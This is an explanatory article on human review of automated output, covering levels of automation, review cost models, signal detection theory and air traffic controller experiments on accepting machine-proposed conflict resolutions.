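# Human review of automated output: why it is hard to predict what will be accepted, modified or rejected

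## Reviewing automated output: the levels between manual work and full automation

In human review of automated output, a machine proposes or starts something and a person, the reviewer, accepts it, modifies it or rejects it. This arrangement lies between manual work, where a person does everything, and full automation, where nobody looks at individual results. Much of the early thinking about it came from work on undersea vehicles and air traffic control, but it is now found wherever software drafts an order, a maintenance instruction or a piece of code for somebody to approve. One claim is that the operator, the person responsible for the work, cannot predict whether a given output will be accepted, modified or rejected. Whether that is true depends a good deal on who is predicting and what they are trying to predict.

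Suppose an air traffic controller has two aircraft converging at the same altitude. A software tool detects the conflict and proposes that one of them turn twenty degrees to the right. If the controller accepts, she can give the instruction by radio or send it to the cockpit by data link with a single keystroke; the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes both routes. If she modifies the proposal, she might order a ten-degree turn, or the same turn a minute later. If she rejects it, she has to find her own solution, such as a descent for the other aircraft, or make sure the two will miss each other anyway, all while they keep getting closer.

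How a controller passes on an instruction probably affects what she does with the proposal. If she speaks it, she has to say a number anyway, so saying ten takes no more effort than saying twenty. If she sends it with a keystroke, accepting the proposal takes the least work and any change adds to it. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that the instruction will be carried out. The National Research Council points out that the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly, so even a good decision by the controller can end badly.

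Researchers have already tried tools of this kind with air traffic controllers. Homola's *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* compared people resolving conflicts by hand, people working interactively with an algorithm, and the algorithm alone, at present-day traffic and at two and three times that level. Routine use is further off, at least in Europe. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which coordinates the modernisation of European air traffic management, plans in its *Automation roadmap* to have tools for the early detection and resolution of conflicts in place by 2035.

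### The ten levels and the four stages

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the scale that most later writers use to classify how work is divided between people and computers. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The familiar ten-line list is a later condensation. The table below gives the version that the National Research Council applied to air traffic control, with a right-hand column added to show where a review can take place.

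| Level | What the computer does | Where a person can review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | No output to review |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The person chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The person chooses among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Before the action, on a single proposal |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Before the action, which waits for approval |
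| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Before the action, while the time lasts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | After the action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | After the action, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it, the computer, so decides | After the action, if a report comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nowhere |

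Levels 4, 5 and 6 create a review step in the strict sense, in which one person can stop one output before it takes effect. At levels 2 and 3 the person is still choosing from a prepared menu, which is closer to manual work, although she may reject the whole menu. From level 7 upwards she can at most reverse what has already happened. Reversing a stock order may be nearly as good as vetoing it, but an aircraft that has already turned is in a different position, so correcting its course is a different problem from preventing the turn.

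Sheridan and Verplank's original table was much more detailed than the short list of levels. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to it and found that it ran to three pages, with one column for what the human does, another for what the computer does, and arrows between them. Its elements included getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Approval was therefore separate from selection, which is easy to miss in the short list's phrase "if the human approves". The table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". That unit fits here because a controller decides on each proposed turn separately, rather than working a whole shift at level 5. Critics doubt that the levels form a true order, but the list is adequate for locating the review step, which is all it is needed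 for here.

The ten-level scale has an important gap, which is that no level provides for modification. The reviewer can only approve or veto, so no level covers a controller who wants the same turn at ten degrees. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) fills part of this gap. It ranks the ways a person can intervene in an automated decision by the mental effort they take. For decisions about single cases, the least demanding is to reject the result and let the decision process resume when new information arrives or a deadline passes. Next is rejecting or modifying the decision for the case at hand, followed by changing the data, thresholds or rules that produced it. In one example, a warehouse system decides to reorder an item, and someone must be able to review the order and adjust the quantity or timing before it goes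 out. The lowest grade also shows that a "rejection" in a system's records can be a postponement, after which the reviewer will face the same question again.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have a different level of automation. In the controller's case, determining which aircraft appear on her screen is acquisition, calculating that two of them will come too close is analysis, choosing a twenty-degree turn is the decision, and transmitting it to the cockpit is the action.

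This matters for review because the reviewer sits at the decision stage and works with whatever information comes from the earlier stages. The National Research Council, which had separated information from decision and action two years before, lists filtering as one thing automation can do to raw data. A filter can highlight the relevant aircraft and grey out the rest, or hide the rest altogether. Suppose that it has hidden a third aircraft and that the proposed turn leads towards it. The controller can review the turn carefully and still approve it, because she never saw the aircraft that should have led her to reject it. Confidence estimates, also on the Council's list, can instead help her see which proposals deserve a longer look.

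### Management by consent and management by exception

At level 5, the machine acts only after a person approves (management by consent). At level 6, it acts unless a person intervenes (management by exception). If a controller does nothing about a proposed turn, the machine therefore makes the turn at level 6 but not at level 5, even if her opinion of it is the same in both cases.

The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) includes two scales for crewless ships that use "delegated" in different ways. In a British industry code, a "Directed" vessel acts only if the operator commands or permits it, while a "Delegated" vessel announces its intention, gives the operator a certain time to object, and then acts. The certification agency Bureau Veritas also has a degree called "human delegated", but it requires a human to confirm each decision. Because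 the same word can describe opposite defaults, a reader does better to check what the vessel does when the operator doesn't respond.

Records of what went ahead are also harder to interpret under management by exception than under management by consent. With consent, someone approved every output that went ahead, however hastily. With exception, a reviewer may have read the output carefully and agreed with it, or nobody may have read it. Johnson and colleagues observe that informing someone in time to stop an action presupposes that they are watching and assessing it as it happens. If they are not, the absence of a veto is very weak evidence of acceptance.

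Requiring consent makes the length of the wait uncertain, because work stops until the reviewer gets to it. A veto period limits the wait but makes it uncertain whether anyone reviewed the output.

The EU's AI Act makes some of the reviewer's powers a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it against other information. The duty does not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital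 Omnibus AI* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation.

### What changes in the middle

An air traffic controller working manually knows her task, such as separating two converging aircraft, though she may not know how long it will take to find a good solution. Under full automation, she has no decision to make about the output. At the levels in between, she must decide whether to accept each proposal, and until she has decided, she knows neither the result nor how long the decision will take. Accepting a proposal may take only a glance, but if she rejects it, she has spent time reviewing it and still has to solve the original conflict, with less time left.

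Reviewing automated output is work that did not exist before the tool arrived, and judging somebody else's turn is a different activity from devising one. Johnson and colleagues argue more generally that automating a subtask creates new dependencies between the people and machines involved, so a machine cannot take over part of a task and leave the rest as it was.

The output alone is also not enough to predict the reviewer's decision. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, calls optimisation algorithms brittle because they take into account only the measurable variables that their designers thought critical in advance. An automated route planner, for example, will usually find the quickest route, but it may have no information about an accident or bad weather along the way. A reviewer who has that information may reject the route for a reason that someone who studied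 only the route could not predict.

Reviewers sometimes reject output for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. Herrmann describes a plant operator who deliberately ignores a warning that a pump needs replacing. She has a spare ready and wants to see whether the old pump really fails, to learn how far she can trust the system. An observer who judged the warning sound would have wrongly predicted that she would accept it.

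The usual design advice, which the National Research Council also gives, is to use lower levels of automation for tasks with more uncertainty and risk. For example, a machine can hand an aircraft over to another controller because the consequences are easy to predict, but a person should keep more of the decision when giving an aircraft an instruction, because the outcome is less certain. This advice seems sensible, but it tends to leave reviewers with the doubtful items, since the easy ones are automated.

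### Whose prediction, and of what

"Operators cannot predict the outcome" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

How well a reviewer can predict her own decision depends heavily on when she makes the prediction. Before the proposal appears, the controller has only her experience of the tool and the traffic in front of her to go on. Once the proposal is on the screen, a glance may tell her nearly everything she needs to know. A correct prediction at that point is also less impressive because she makes the decision herself, and after predicting that she will reject the turn, she may look for reasons to reject it.

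The person running an automated system may be predicting someone else's decision. For example, a clerk who oversees warehouse software may need a purchasing manager to sign off its orders, and a programmer may need a colleague to approve a change made by a coding tool. The clerk may know the item and the supplier very well, but he doesn't know how the manager views this month's budget or how she currently feels about that supplier. He can learn her habits over time. When the same person runs the system and reviews its output, she is predicting her own decision.

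Designers and managers are concerned instead with what happens across many decisions, which affects how many reviewers to employ, how long the queue will grow and whether the tool is worth having. Cummings remarks that engineers often have little training in dealing with the variability of human performance, and that many would rather design systems without a human. But variability between single decisions need not trouble a manager much, because much of it averages out.

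Suppose that reviewers accept 80 per cent of a tool's proposals. This is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome before anyone knows anything about the particular case. If a thousand proposals arrive each day and the decisions are independent of one another, reviewers will accept between about 775 and 825 of them on nineteen days out of twenty. A manager can use that range to plan, but the base rate is much less useful to a reviewer considering the next proposal. If she guesses "accept" every time, she will be right four times in five but will never identify a proposal that she will reject.

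The same applies to review time. If accepting a proposal takes ten seconds, and rejecting it and solving the problem by hand takes two minutes, the average at an 80% acceptance rate is 32 seconds. A thousand proposals then need just under nine hours of work, which is useful to know when drawing up a rota, although no single proposal takes 32 seconds.

The average can mislead the manager too. That example generously assumes independence, but one storm may cause a whole afternoon of rejections. The National Research Council warns that a reliability figure for equipment, such as .997, is an estimate of a mean, and that without the spread around it nobody can tell what the best and worst cases look like. The same applies to acceptance figures. Homola reports that the algorithm's solutions were "generally acceptable", which is encouraging but does not identify the solutions that a particular controller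 would have refused.

Decisions can be predictable even when acceptances and rejections are evenly split. Suppose a controller accepts every proposed turn in clear weather and rejects every one near a storm. If half the proposals come near storms, her acceptance rate is 50 per cent. Someone who knew only that rate could do no better than chance at predicting her decisions, but a colleague who also knew the weather could predict every one.

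## Theory: what a review costs and when its outcome is uncertain

An automated tool saves time only if reviewing its output, and then editing or redoing whatever isn't good enough, takes less time than doing the work by hand. The reviewer may also miss a mistake that costs somebody time or money later. The expected cost of one output, meaning the average over many outputs of the same kind, is therefore:

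*expected cost = review time + P(modify) × editing time + P(reject) × time to do the task by hand + expected loss from errors that pass*

Here P(modify) and P(reject) are the probabilities that she will modify or reject the output.

Ignoring losses for now, suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, reviewing an output takes three minutes and editing one takes another four. If the reviewer accepts 50 per cent of outputs, modifies 30 per cent and rejects 20 per cent, the average time is 3 + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 10) = 6.2 minutes, so the tool saves 3.8 minutes per task. An accepted output takes 3 minutes, a modified one takes 7, and a rejected one takes 13, which is three more than doing the task by hand from the start.

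With a worse tool, whose outputs take four minutes to review, she might accept only 20 per cent, modify 30 per cent and reject 50 per cent. The average is then 4 + 1.2 + 5 = 10.2 minutes, slightly more than working by hand. A manager could easily think the tool is helping, because she still uses half of its outputs. If she still modifies 30 per cent, the tool saves time only when she rejects fewer than 48 per cent.

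*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses a simpler version of this calculation. An expert reviews the model's work and does the task by hand if the work isn't good enough, so the formula has no separate term for light editing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the formula to GPT-5. An expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's version, which takes about 4.5 minutes to generate. Graders preferred the model's version to the expert's own 39 per cent of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61 per cent from scratch, the average time per task is about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. Even if she accepted everything, review time would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

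### Long cases and errors that pass

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and wait for someone's attention. The average wait depends on both the average time per task and the average of the *squared* time per task, so a few very long tasks have a large effect on it.

In their illustrative example, manual work takes an hour on average and varies little. With an AI tool, every draft takes half an hour to review, but 15 per cent of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later causes more than two hours of extra work. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes with the tool and 33 minutes without it. The tool shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because a team working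 by hand is then close to overloaded. In the ten-minute example above, even a rejected output takes only 13 minutes, so without such long cases the better tool also shortens the wait.

The cost must also include escaped errors. People working by hand make mistakes too, so a fair comparison counts only the extra errors made with the tool. Lijo makes this comparison for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 per cent were right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred. It was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right, which seems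 an optimistic assumption for most consulting work.

### When an output is worth checking

So far the reviewer has checked everything, but she can also accept an output without looking. Checking is worthwhile if:

*P(error) × P(catching it) × loss > cost of checking*

Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches 60 per cent of errors, and an error that gets through takes up 200 minutes more than fixing it now would. If 3 per cent of outputs contain an error, a check saves 0.03 × 0.6 × 200 = 3.6 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If only 2 per cent do, it saves 2.4 minutes and isn't worth doing. The error rate at which a check breaks even is 2.5 per cent. The catch rate is assumed here, but experimenters can measure it, and it matters as much as the stakes do. If a reviewer would never spot an error, looking for it saves nothing, however much harm the error could do.

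Near the threshold, small changes can reverse the reviewer's decision. After finding one bad output, she may raise her estimate of the error rate from 2 to 3 per cent and start checking. On a busy afternoon, three minutes of her time may be worth as much as four minutes on a quiet one. That raises the threshold to 3.3 per cent, so she stops checking outputs with a 3 per cent risk. If instead the loss rises to 300 minutes, the threshold falls to 1.7 per cent and she checks outputs with a 2 per cent risk. An observer would probably call her inconsistent, although she follows the same rule throughout.

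These decisions are hard to predict, but on average they don't matter very much. At an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent, the wrong choice wastes an average of 0.6 of a minute per output, although the occasional missed error still wastes the full 200 minutes.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, behaves near such a threshold. The reviewer checked nine figures in short financial briefs against company filings. The prompt set the time for each lookup at three minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the error rate as 2 per cent, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 10 per cent and above, every review covered all nine figures. At 5 per cent, where a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30, the reviewer checked everything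 in 54 per cent of cases. So even for a single model with these times written into its prompt, whether it checked everything was close to a coin toss near the break-even point. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, who rarely have the trade-off set out so clearly.

Reviewers can also vary how long they spend on a check. Lijo's theoretical model assumes that the chance of an error remaining undetected falls exponentially with checking time. The best checking time is then κ × ln(q/q†), where κ is the average time needed to find an error, q is the risk that a draft contains one, and q† is the risk below which checking isn't worthwhile. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if missed, q† is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. A reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10 per cent risk of error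 and about 4 minutes on one with a 2 per cent risk.

A reviewer who knows the tool's error rate and checks for the best length of time will therefore let through errors in 0.85 per cent of drafts, whatever the error rate, as long as it is above q†. If the tool improves but its error rate stays above q†, she spends less time checking, and the same share of finished drafts contain errors.

Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar threshold, but they let the value of the reviewer's time depend on how many other tasks are waiting. In one of their examples, the drafts become riskier on average while tasks keep arriving at the same rate. Riskier drafts need more checking, which lengthens the queue and makes each minute of the reviewer's time more valuable. The threshold for checking a draft therefore rises from a risk of about 11 per cent to about 33 per cent. A reviewer would check a draft with a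 20 per cent risk in the original situation but accept it unchecked in the busier one.

### Signal detection: ability and caution

After checking an output, the reviewer must still decide whether it is good enough. Signal detection theory is the standard account of such decisions, in which someone must distinguish two kinds of thing that can look alike. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems and adds that their prior beliefs and expected costs affect how they interpret what they see.

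Suppose each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Flawed outputs look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. Her *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which she starts rejecting. Two equally sensitive reviewers can reject very different numbers of outputs if one is more cautious.

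*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which deals with language models that review recommendations, considers two possible effects of giving the reviewer a longer record of the steps behind a recommendation. The longer record might make errors harder to catch, which would lower the reviewer's sensitivity. Or it might make the reviewer more suspicious of everything, which would shift the criterion and lead to more rejections of correct work. A count of rejections can't show which has happened, because it doesn't separate rejected errors from rejected correct work.

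The best criterion depends on how common flaws are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to calculate it. For a reviewer, the rule is to reject an output if her level of suspicion is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where:

*β = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of flawed outputs) × (cost of rejecting a sound output ÷ cost avoided by rejecting a flawed one)*

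The table below applies this to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 who can only accept or reject. Each time she rejects an output, she has to do ten minutes of manual work.

| Share of outputs with a flaw | Loss if a flawed output passes | Flawed outputs she should reject | Sound outputs she should reject | All outputs she should reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 minutes | 77% | 23% | 28% |
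| 2% | 100 minutes | 35% | 3% | 4% |
| 2% | 1,000 minutes | 89% | 39% | 40% |

The reviewer is equally able in all three rows. When flaws become rarer, she *should* let nearly two thirds of them through, because catching more would mean redoing too much good work. An auditor who looked only at the errors she missed would think she had become careless. If the loss is then raised tenfold, she should reject two outputs in five, although only one in fifty has a flaw. In every row, most of the outputs she rejects are sound, so a perfect test for flaws would predict her rejections poorly, even though she is looking only for flaws.

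The reviewer should also adjust her criterion based on information from the machine. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with a classification system does best with two criteria, one for when the system raises an alert and another for when it doesn't. If a tool marks some of its own outputs as doubtful, the reviewer should reject those on weaker suspicion than the rest. A colleague who couldn't see the marks would find her accepting one output and rejecting another that looked the same.

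Signal detection theory is harder to apply to modification. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the standard version puts every case into one of two categories and usually allows only two responses. They propose a version in which a case can belong to both categories to some degree, which suits an output that is mostly right. But whether a reviewer modifies or rejects an output depends on how much work the repair would take, which is separate from how sure she is that something is wrong. She may be certain, rather than moderately suspicious, that a date is wrong and still modify the output because a date takes seconds to correct.

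### A person, a machine, or both

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses the same inputs to decide whether a person or a machine should be responsible for detecting failures. The inputs are the probability that a failure occurs, the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and how much is gained by right decisions and lost by wrong ones. Whichever has the higher expected value should do the job.

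Suppose a person misses 20 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 2 per cent of normal cases, while a machine misses 5 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 6 per cent of normal cases. Each miss wastes 500 minutes and each false alarm wastes 10. If one case in a hundred is a failure, the person's mistakes waste about 1.2 minutes per case and the machine's about 0.8, so the machine should do the job. If one in a thousand is a failure, the person's mistakes waste about 0.3 minutes per case and the machine's about 0.6, so the person should do it, even though neither's accuracy has changed.

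In most review work, however, the person and the machine work together, and the machine that performs best alone may not be the best one to work with. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and the person who responds to it as a single detection system. Designers usually set an alarm to get the best balance of detections and false alarms from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, because the results depend heavily on how the person handles alerts, which depends on their workload.

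The machine from the example above shows how this can happen. In 10,000 cases with 100 failures, it raises 95 correct alerts and 594 false ones. If the person monitoring it has time to investigate only 250 alerts, and cannot tell in advance which are real, she will find about 34 failures. If an engineer makes the alarm stricter, so that it misses 20 per cent of failures but raises false alarms in only 2 per cent of normal cases, it will raise 80 correct alerts and 198 false ones. By investigating 250 of these, she will find about 72 failures, roughly twice as many as before, even though the stricter alarm is worse on its own by Sheridan and Parasuraman's calculation.

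### Leaving a tool unused

A reviewer can also reject a tool altogether, which can be the best policy even when the tool works as intended (Kirlik, 1991, *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*; published as a journal article in 1993).

Kirlik was trying to explain an unexpected result from a helicopter simulation. Each participant flew a scout helicopter while typing commands to four other aircraft. The scout had an autopilot, which flew at no more than 75 per cent of the speed possible by hand and used more fuel. The experimenters expected people to fly by hand, switch on the autopilot to type, and then take over again. None of the five people who flew alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched back and forth at times unrelated to their typing.

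Part of the explanation is that the autopilot took five to ten seconds to set up, while a typing session lasted only five to fifteen seconds. Some commands were also urgent, and any delay could mean losing an aircraft. Kirlik built a mathematical model of the choice, called a Markov decision process, in which the pilot is always in one of four situations (flying by hand or on autopilot, with or without something to type) and chooses a mode of control in each. Solving the model gives the set of choices with the greatest reward over time.

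If a pilot has to type for 10 seconds after every 40 seconds of flying and never uses the autopilot, she keeps the scout moving for four fifths of the time. If she performs 40 per cent better than the autopilot when she is flying, she scores about 1.1 points a second, against 1 for leaving the autopilot on throughout. With an autopilot that took one second to set up, she could score 1.3 by switching it on whenever she types. If set-up takes more than seven seconds, she does better without the autopilot. When delays to typing are very harmful, switching is worthwhile only if set-up takes a second or less.

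On this account, several of the participants may have been acting sensibly. Kirlik could not measure how much a delay really set them back, so the model shows only that their behaviour *could* have been the best available. It also reveals a gap in the cost formula at the start of this section, which counts time only from the moment an output appears. If a person must spend several minutes instructing a tool before it produces anything, the formula should include those minutes, which may be reason enough not to use the tool.

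### When the machine should ask

The system makes a similar decision before anything reaches the reviewer. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar or fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then compared the expected utility of doing nothing, asking, and going ahead. An option's expected utility is the total value of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.

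The values below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented to illustrate the method.

| What the program does | Value if the user wants an appointment | Value if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Asks her | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Goes ahead | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the probability is below 25 per cent, ask if it is between 25 and 75 per cent, and go ahead above that. The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If she is in a hurry, for example, failing to help when she wants help is worse, and lowering the value of that outcome from 0.2 to 0 means the program should start asking at 20 per cent. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window is more of a nuisance, so the program should require a higher probability before going ahead.

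Under Horvitz's method, if LookOut's estimates are accurate, it asks the user a question only when the chance that she will say yes is between 25 and 75 per cent. Her answers would be hard to predict, largely because the program had already dealt with the easy emails without asking. Selecting cases for review this way can make a reviewer look much less predictable than she is across the work as a whole.

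### Measuring outcome uncertainty

Entropy, a measure from information theory, puts a number on how uncertain an outcome is:

*H = −Σ p log₂ p*

Entropy is the negative sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a reviewer accepts 50 per cent of outputs, modifies 30 per cent and rejects 20 per cent, the entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits. The maximum for three outcomes is 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. If the reviewer accepts 90 per cent and modifies and rejects 5 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.57 bits.

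How uncertain a tool's outcomes are does not determine how much time it saves. The two tools at the start of this section had outcomes of 50/30/20 and 20/30/50 per cent. Both have an entropy of 1.49 bits, because the percentages are the same in a different order, but one saves almost four minutes per task and the other wastes time. Entropy also treats all wrong guesses alike, whereas a person planning her day would much rather mistake an acceptance for a modification (four minutes) than for a rejection (ten minutes).

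The figure also depends on what the person predicting knows. Suppose that half of the outputs concern routine cases, which the reviewer accepts, modifies and rejects in the proportions 80/15/5, and half concern unusual cases, for which the proportions are 20/45/35. The overall proportions are then 50/30/20, as before. For someone who can tell the two kinds apart, the average entropy falls from 1.49 to 1.20 bits, and the share of correct guesses rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. But the entropy for the unusual cases alone is 1.51 bits, slightly more than before. Extra information reduces uncertainty on average, but it can also show that a particular case is harder to predict than it seemed.

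Low entropy does not guarantee a good prediction either. An operator who believes the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of outputs, when the true figure is 50 per cent, will feel fairly sure of the outcome and will often be wrong.

### Unknown probabilities and a moving criterion

All of these models need probabilities that reviewers don't usually have. Lijo calculates how many outputs somebody would have to audit, without finding an error, to be 95 per cent confident that checking is unnecessary. The number is roughly three divided by the threshold error rate, so the threshold of 0.85 per cent requires 352 clean drafts on the same kind of task. An update to the tool could make that count out of date.

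Reviewers also learn slowly from their own decisions. A reviewer who rejects an output and does the task by hand may never find out whether the original would have worked. If she accepts a flawed output, she may learn of the flaw months later or not at all. Her estimate of the error rate is therefore based on the mistakes she happened to catch, which are a biased sample.

Underestimating a tool's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, with the same five minutes to find an error, a reviewer who thinks a fairly unreliable tool is ten times better than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. If she thinks the tool is ten times worse than it is, she loses about 7 minutes. The AI reviewer showed the same pattern. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3 per cent and the true rate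 was 30, 29 of 40 reviews involved no lookups, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figures survived.

Even people who know how accurate a tool is may not act on it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) starts from the rule that a rational person relies on an aid whenever that gives a better result. In its experiments, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, with help from a computer. In one set of experiments, the students saw the computer's answer only after giving their own. At the end they chose whether a small reward should depend on their answers or on the computer's. Among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81 per cent still chose their own answers. When other students saw the computer's answer first, the bigger problem was following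 it too readily. They were wrong 27 per cent of the time when the computer was wrong, and 13 per cent of the time when it was right. The two groups made different decisions, so the comparison is only indirect, but it suggests that people's reliance on a machine depends partly on whether they see its answer before or after giving their own, which none of the cost formulas takes into account.

In the simple version of signal detection theory, the reviewer's criterion is also fixed. A real reviewer's criterion probably drifts as she gets tired, as the queue grows or after she catches a serious mistake. Suppose the criterion of the reviewer in the first row of the signal detection table rises by a quarter of a standard deviation between morning and afternoon. She can still tell flawed outputs from sound ones equally well, but she now rejects 69 per cent of flawed outputs instead of 77, and 16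 per cent of sound ones instead of 23. Her decision changes on about 7 per cent of all outputs. A colleague who knew her exact morning criterion and used it to predict her afternoon decisions would be wrong about all of those outputs.

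## Experiments on reviewers who disagree with each other and with themselves

A reviewer whose criterion drifts may accept a proposal one day and reject it on another. A European research project called MUFASA tested for this in air traffic controllers. The researchers recorded how each controller solved a set of conflicts between aircraft by hand. About three weeks later, they showed the controllers some of their own solutions, presented as advice from a machine. The controllers rejected a quarter of these solutions.

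The project studied strategic conformance, the match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the individual reviewer's. The idea is that people turn down workable advice partly because they would have done the job differently. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, points out that this matters only if people differ from one another, because one tool would suit all controllers if they solved a conflict the same way. Each person must also be fairly consistent, because a tool would have no personal style to match if controllers never solved the same conflict the same way twice.

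### The replay experiment

Earlier projects had tried to build software that solves conflicts as controllers do, but they could not guarantee that its solution would match a particular controller's. MUFASA avoided this problem by using no conflict-solving software. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve handled en-route traffic, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a tower. Their average experience was only two and a half years.

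In the first week, each controller worked through sixteen two-minute traffic scenarios by hand. Every scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, plus other traffic to distract from it. The sixteen were variations of four scenarios, each shown four times, rotated and with new names for its entry and exit points so that controllers would not recognise it. Controllers could change an aircraft's heading or speed but not its altitude, and a ring around the selected aircraft showed which headings were safe.

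The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recordings into advice. When the controllers came back, an "automated" aid proposed a new heading, a new speed or both for one of the two aircraft, and they had fifteen seconds to accept or reject the proposal. Half the proposals repeated the controller's own solution to that conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently, for example by turning the other aircraft. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

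| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations from the overall mean | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were all statistically significant. In total, the controllers accepted 337 of 512 proposals, or 65.8 per cent, and rejected 64 of the 256 that repeated their own solutions. (Those totals imply 32 proposals per controller, although Westin describes sixteen assisted runs each. Possibly everyone did the runs twice, once under management by consent and once under management by exception.)

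Controllers clearly preferred their own solutions, but this preference helps little in predicting a single decision. Guessing "accept" every time would have been right in 65.8 per cent of cases. Knowing which proposals were the controller's own would not have improved this accuracy, because "accept" is the best guess for both kinds. That knowledge reduces the average entropy of a decision only from 0.93 to 0.90 bits.

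Some of the gap between the two columns may also come from differences in the quality of the solutions rather than personal style. Suppose twelve of the sixteen controllers solve a conflict by turning one aircraft right, because that is the better solution, and four do something else. Twelve controllers will then see the better solution as their "own" and the worse one as their colleague's, and only four will see the reverse. Even if every controller judged purely on quality, "own" solutions would do better on average. The experiment can't separate this effect from a preference for one's own methods.

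The amount of traffic seemed to matter as much as the origin of the advice. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of proposals in heavy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not evaluate the advice fully. This is plausible, but the heavy and light scenarios also contained different conflicts, so some of the advice may have been better in heavy traffic.

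### Three explanations for the rejected replays

The same researchers ran a follow-up in 2015 to find out why controllers had rejected their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, considered three explanations: controllers are inconsistent over time, they are biased against advice from machines, or the display affected how they saw the advice. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees and five experienced.

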